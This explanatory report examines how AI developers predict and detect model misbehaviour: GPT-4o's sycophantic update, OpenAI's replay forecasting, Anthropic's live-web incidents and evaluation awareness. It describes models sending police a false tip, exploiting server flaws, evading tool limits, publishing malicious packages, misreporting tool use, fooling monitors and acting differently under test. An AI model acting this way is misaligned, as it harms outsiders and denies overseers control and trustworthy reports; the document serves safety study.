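The A/B test probably shared an error with the training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Asking different users could not correct a bias towards agreeable answers if most users have it.

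A quick rating may also measure the wrong thing. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy an answer that endorses a bad decision and regret the decision a month later.

Deployment exposed the problem within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI could discover the problem this quickly because the behaviour was easy for users to see. A rarer fault, or one that users could not recognize, might have lasted much longer.

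The experts' impressions turned out to be the best warning, but one success does not show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and in its account it does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Its explanation of the cause is also tentative. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, made the model more sycophantic in combination. It gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update.

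OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The new tests should prevent a repeat of this failure, but finding the next unexpected one requires a method that does not depend on predicting it.

### Replaying real conversations

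OpenAI approaches that problem by testing an unreleased model on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The researchers treat the resulting rates as forecasts, which they check after the release by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

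The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers removed identifying information from the conversations, which came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to only part of ChatGPT's use.

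For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a procedure they had changed after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

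That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release. A forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues used those rates as one of two baseline forecasts. The other came from Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests that covers only forbidden content and was built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table shows in how many GPT-5.4 categories the replay method was more accurate than each baseline.

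| Baseline | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 11 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that the replay method would beat a forecast of no change, but they report that overall it did not. They emphasize its better results for large changes, which matter most to a developer. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed a lot, and a developer cannot know before the release which categories those will be.

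The replay method compares more favorably with Challenging Prompts. Across several releases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7, about as often as a coin toss. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model, that error rates on these deliberately hard prompts do not represent average use. Hard prompts can help developers find weaknesses even when they are a poor guide to whether a new model will misbehave more often.

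The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found it in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have learned of it before releasing GPT-5.1. The researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment from the period, so this result is weak evidence of how many others such an audit would catch.

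To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were ones GPT-5.4 had actually received, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The researchers compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2 to isolate the effect of using an older model's conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without that problem the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the problem was a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

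Real rates also change without a new release. For a typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes were between models. OpenAI adjusts its models' standing instructions during a deployment, so users may not account for all of this variation.

### What the replay cannot check

The forecast and the "real" rate depend on the same graders. If a grader overlooks half of all deceptive replies, it halves both numbers and the forecast looks just as accurate. The study therefore tests whether replayed conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the graders recognize misbehaviour. For some categories, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

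OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur about 10 times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. Developers still need tests that provoke rare and severe failures, even though those tests cannot show how often the failures will happen.

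Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are harder to replay than chats because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use, among other aids, a judge model mistook the simulation for the real record 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 11.6 per cent without those aids. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes that it would also have made.

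Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, so outsiders can roughly check a developer's forecasts.

### Unintended actions on real websites

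Some developers have tested agents on live websites, where a failure can affect outsiders before anyone has examined the results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction on data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

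Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic already sold, was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

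Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not noticed it either, because the notification had gone to spam. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. The incidents happened in tests and internal use, so they do not show how often customers' agents do similar things.

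Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four incidents it had already disclosed. In those incidents, Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

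In its September 2026 assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test and is adapting its audits to include much longer tasks, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

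Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. As with GPT-4o, a clear preference among users outweighed a weak sign of trouble. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

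A record of incidents can stay incomplete even when a company is looking for failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

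Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because its written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. Written reasoning often helps people detect misbehaviour, but in this case removing Mythos 5's reasoning raised the share of flagged actions to about half.

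### Evaluation awareness

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can separate a test result from behaviour in use even when the tasks are otherwise identical. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m(T) when it believes it is in a test and at rate m(R) when it believes the situation is real. It takes a share q(test) of actual tests for tests, and a share q(use) of real situations. Then:

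rate in tests − rate in use = (q(test) − q(use)) × (m(T) − m(R))

A model might misbehave in 1 per cent of the situations it takes for tests and 10 per cent of those it takes for real use. If it recognizes 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real use for tests, it would misbehave in about 1.1 per cent of tests and 9.6 per cent of real use. Adding more tests of the same kind would not reduce this gap. Researchers have to make tests harder to recognize or train the model to behave the same way in both settings.

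Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test (%) | Mentions an alignment test (%) | Reasons about oversight (%) |
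|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |

Replayed conversations were much closer to real use than any of the ordinary tests, which is a strong argument for using replays. The first column needs some caution, though, because the model often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Recognizing a test when asked is also different from noticing it unprompted, and neither proves that the model changes its behaviour. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

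Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk discussing joint research with OpenAI, reports a rise in this awareness from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run. Some alignment training at least doubled it in OpenAI's o3 model. This complicates any experiment that compares a model before and after such training, because a better score could mean that the model behaves better or that it recognizes the test more often.

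Mistaking reality for a simulation can also be dangerous. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and kept attacking. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because so many of their training environments are simulated. Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, but later decided it had trusted the models' statements too much. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

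Anthropic then recreated the scenario in a simulation to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. One or both might have stopped if the targets had been real, so the 30 per cent figure may overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said that real targets were simulated, so Anthropic can't assume that a model that attacks only what it calls a simulation would leave real systems alone.
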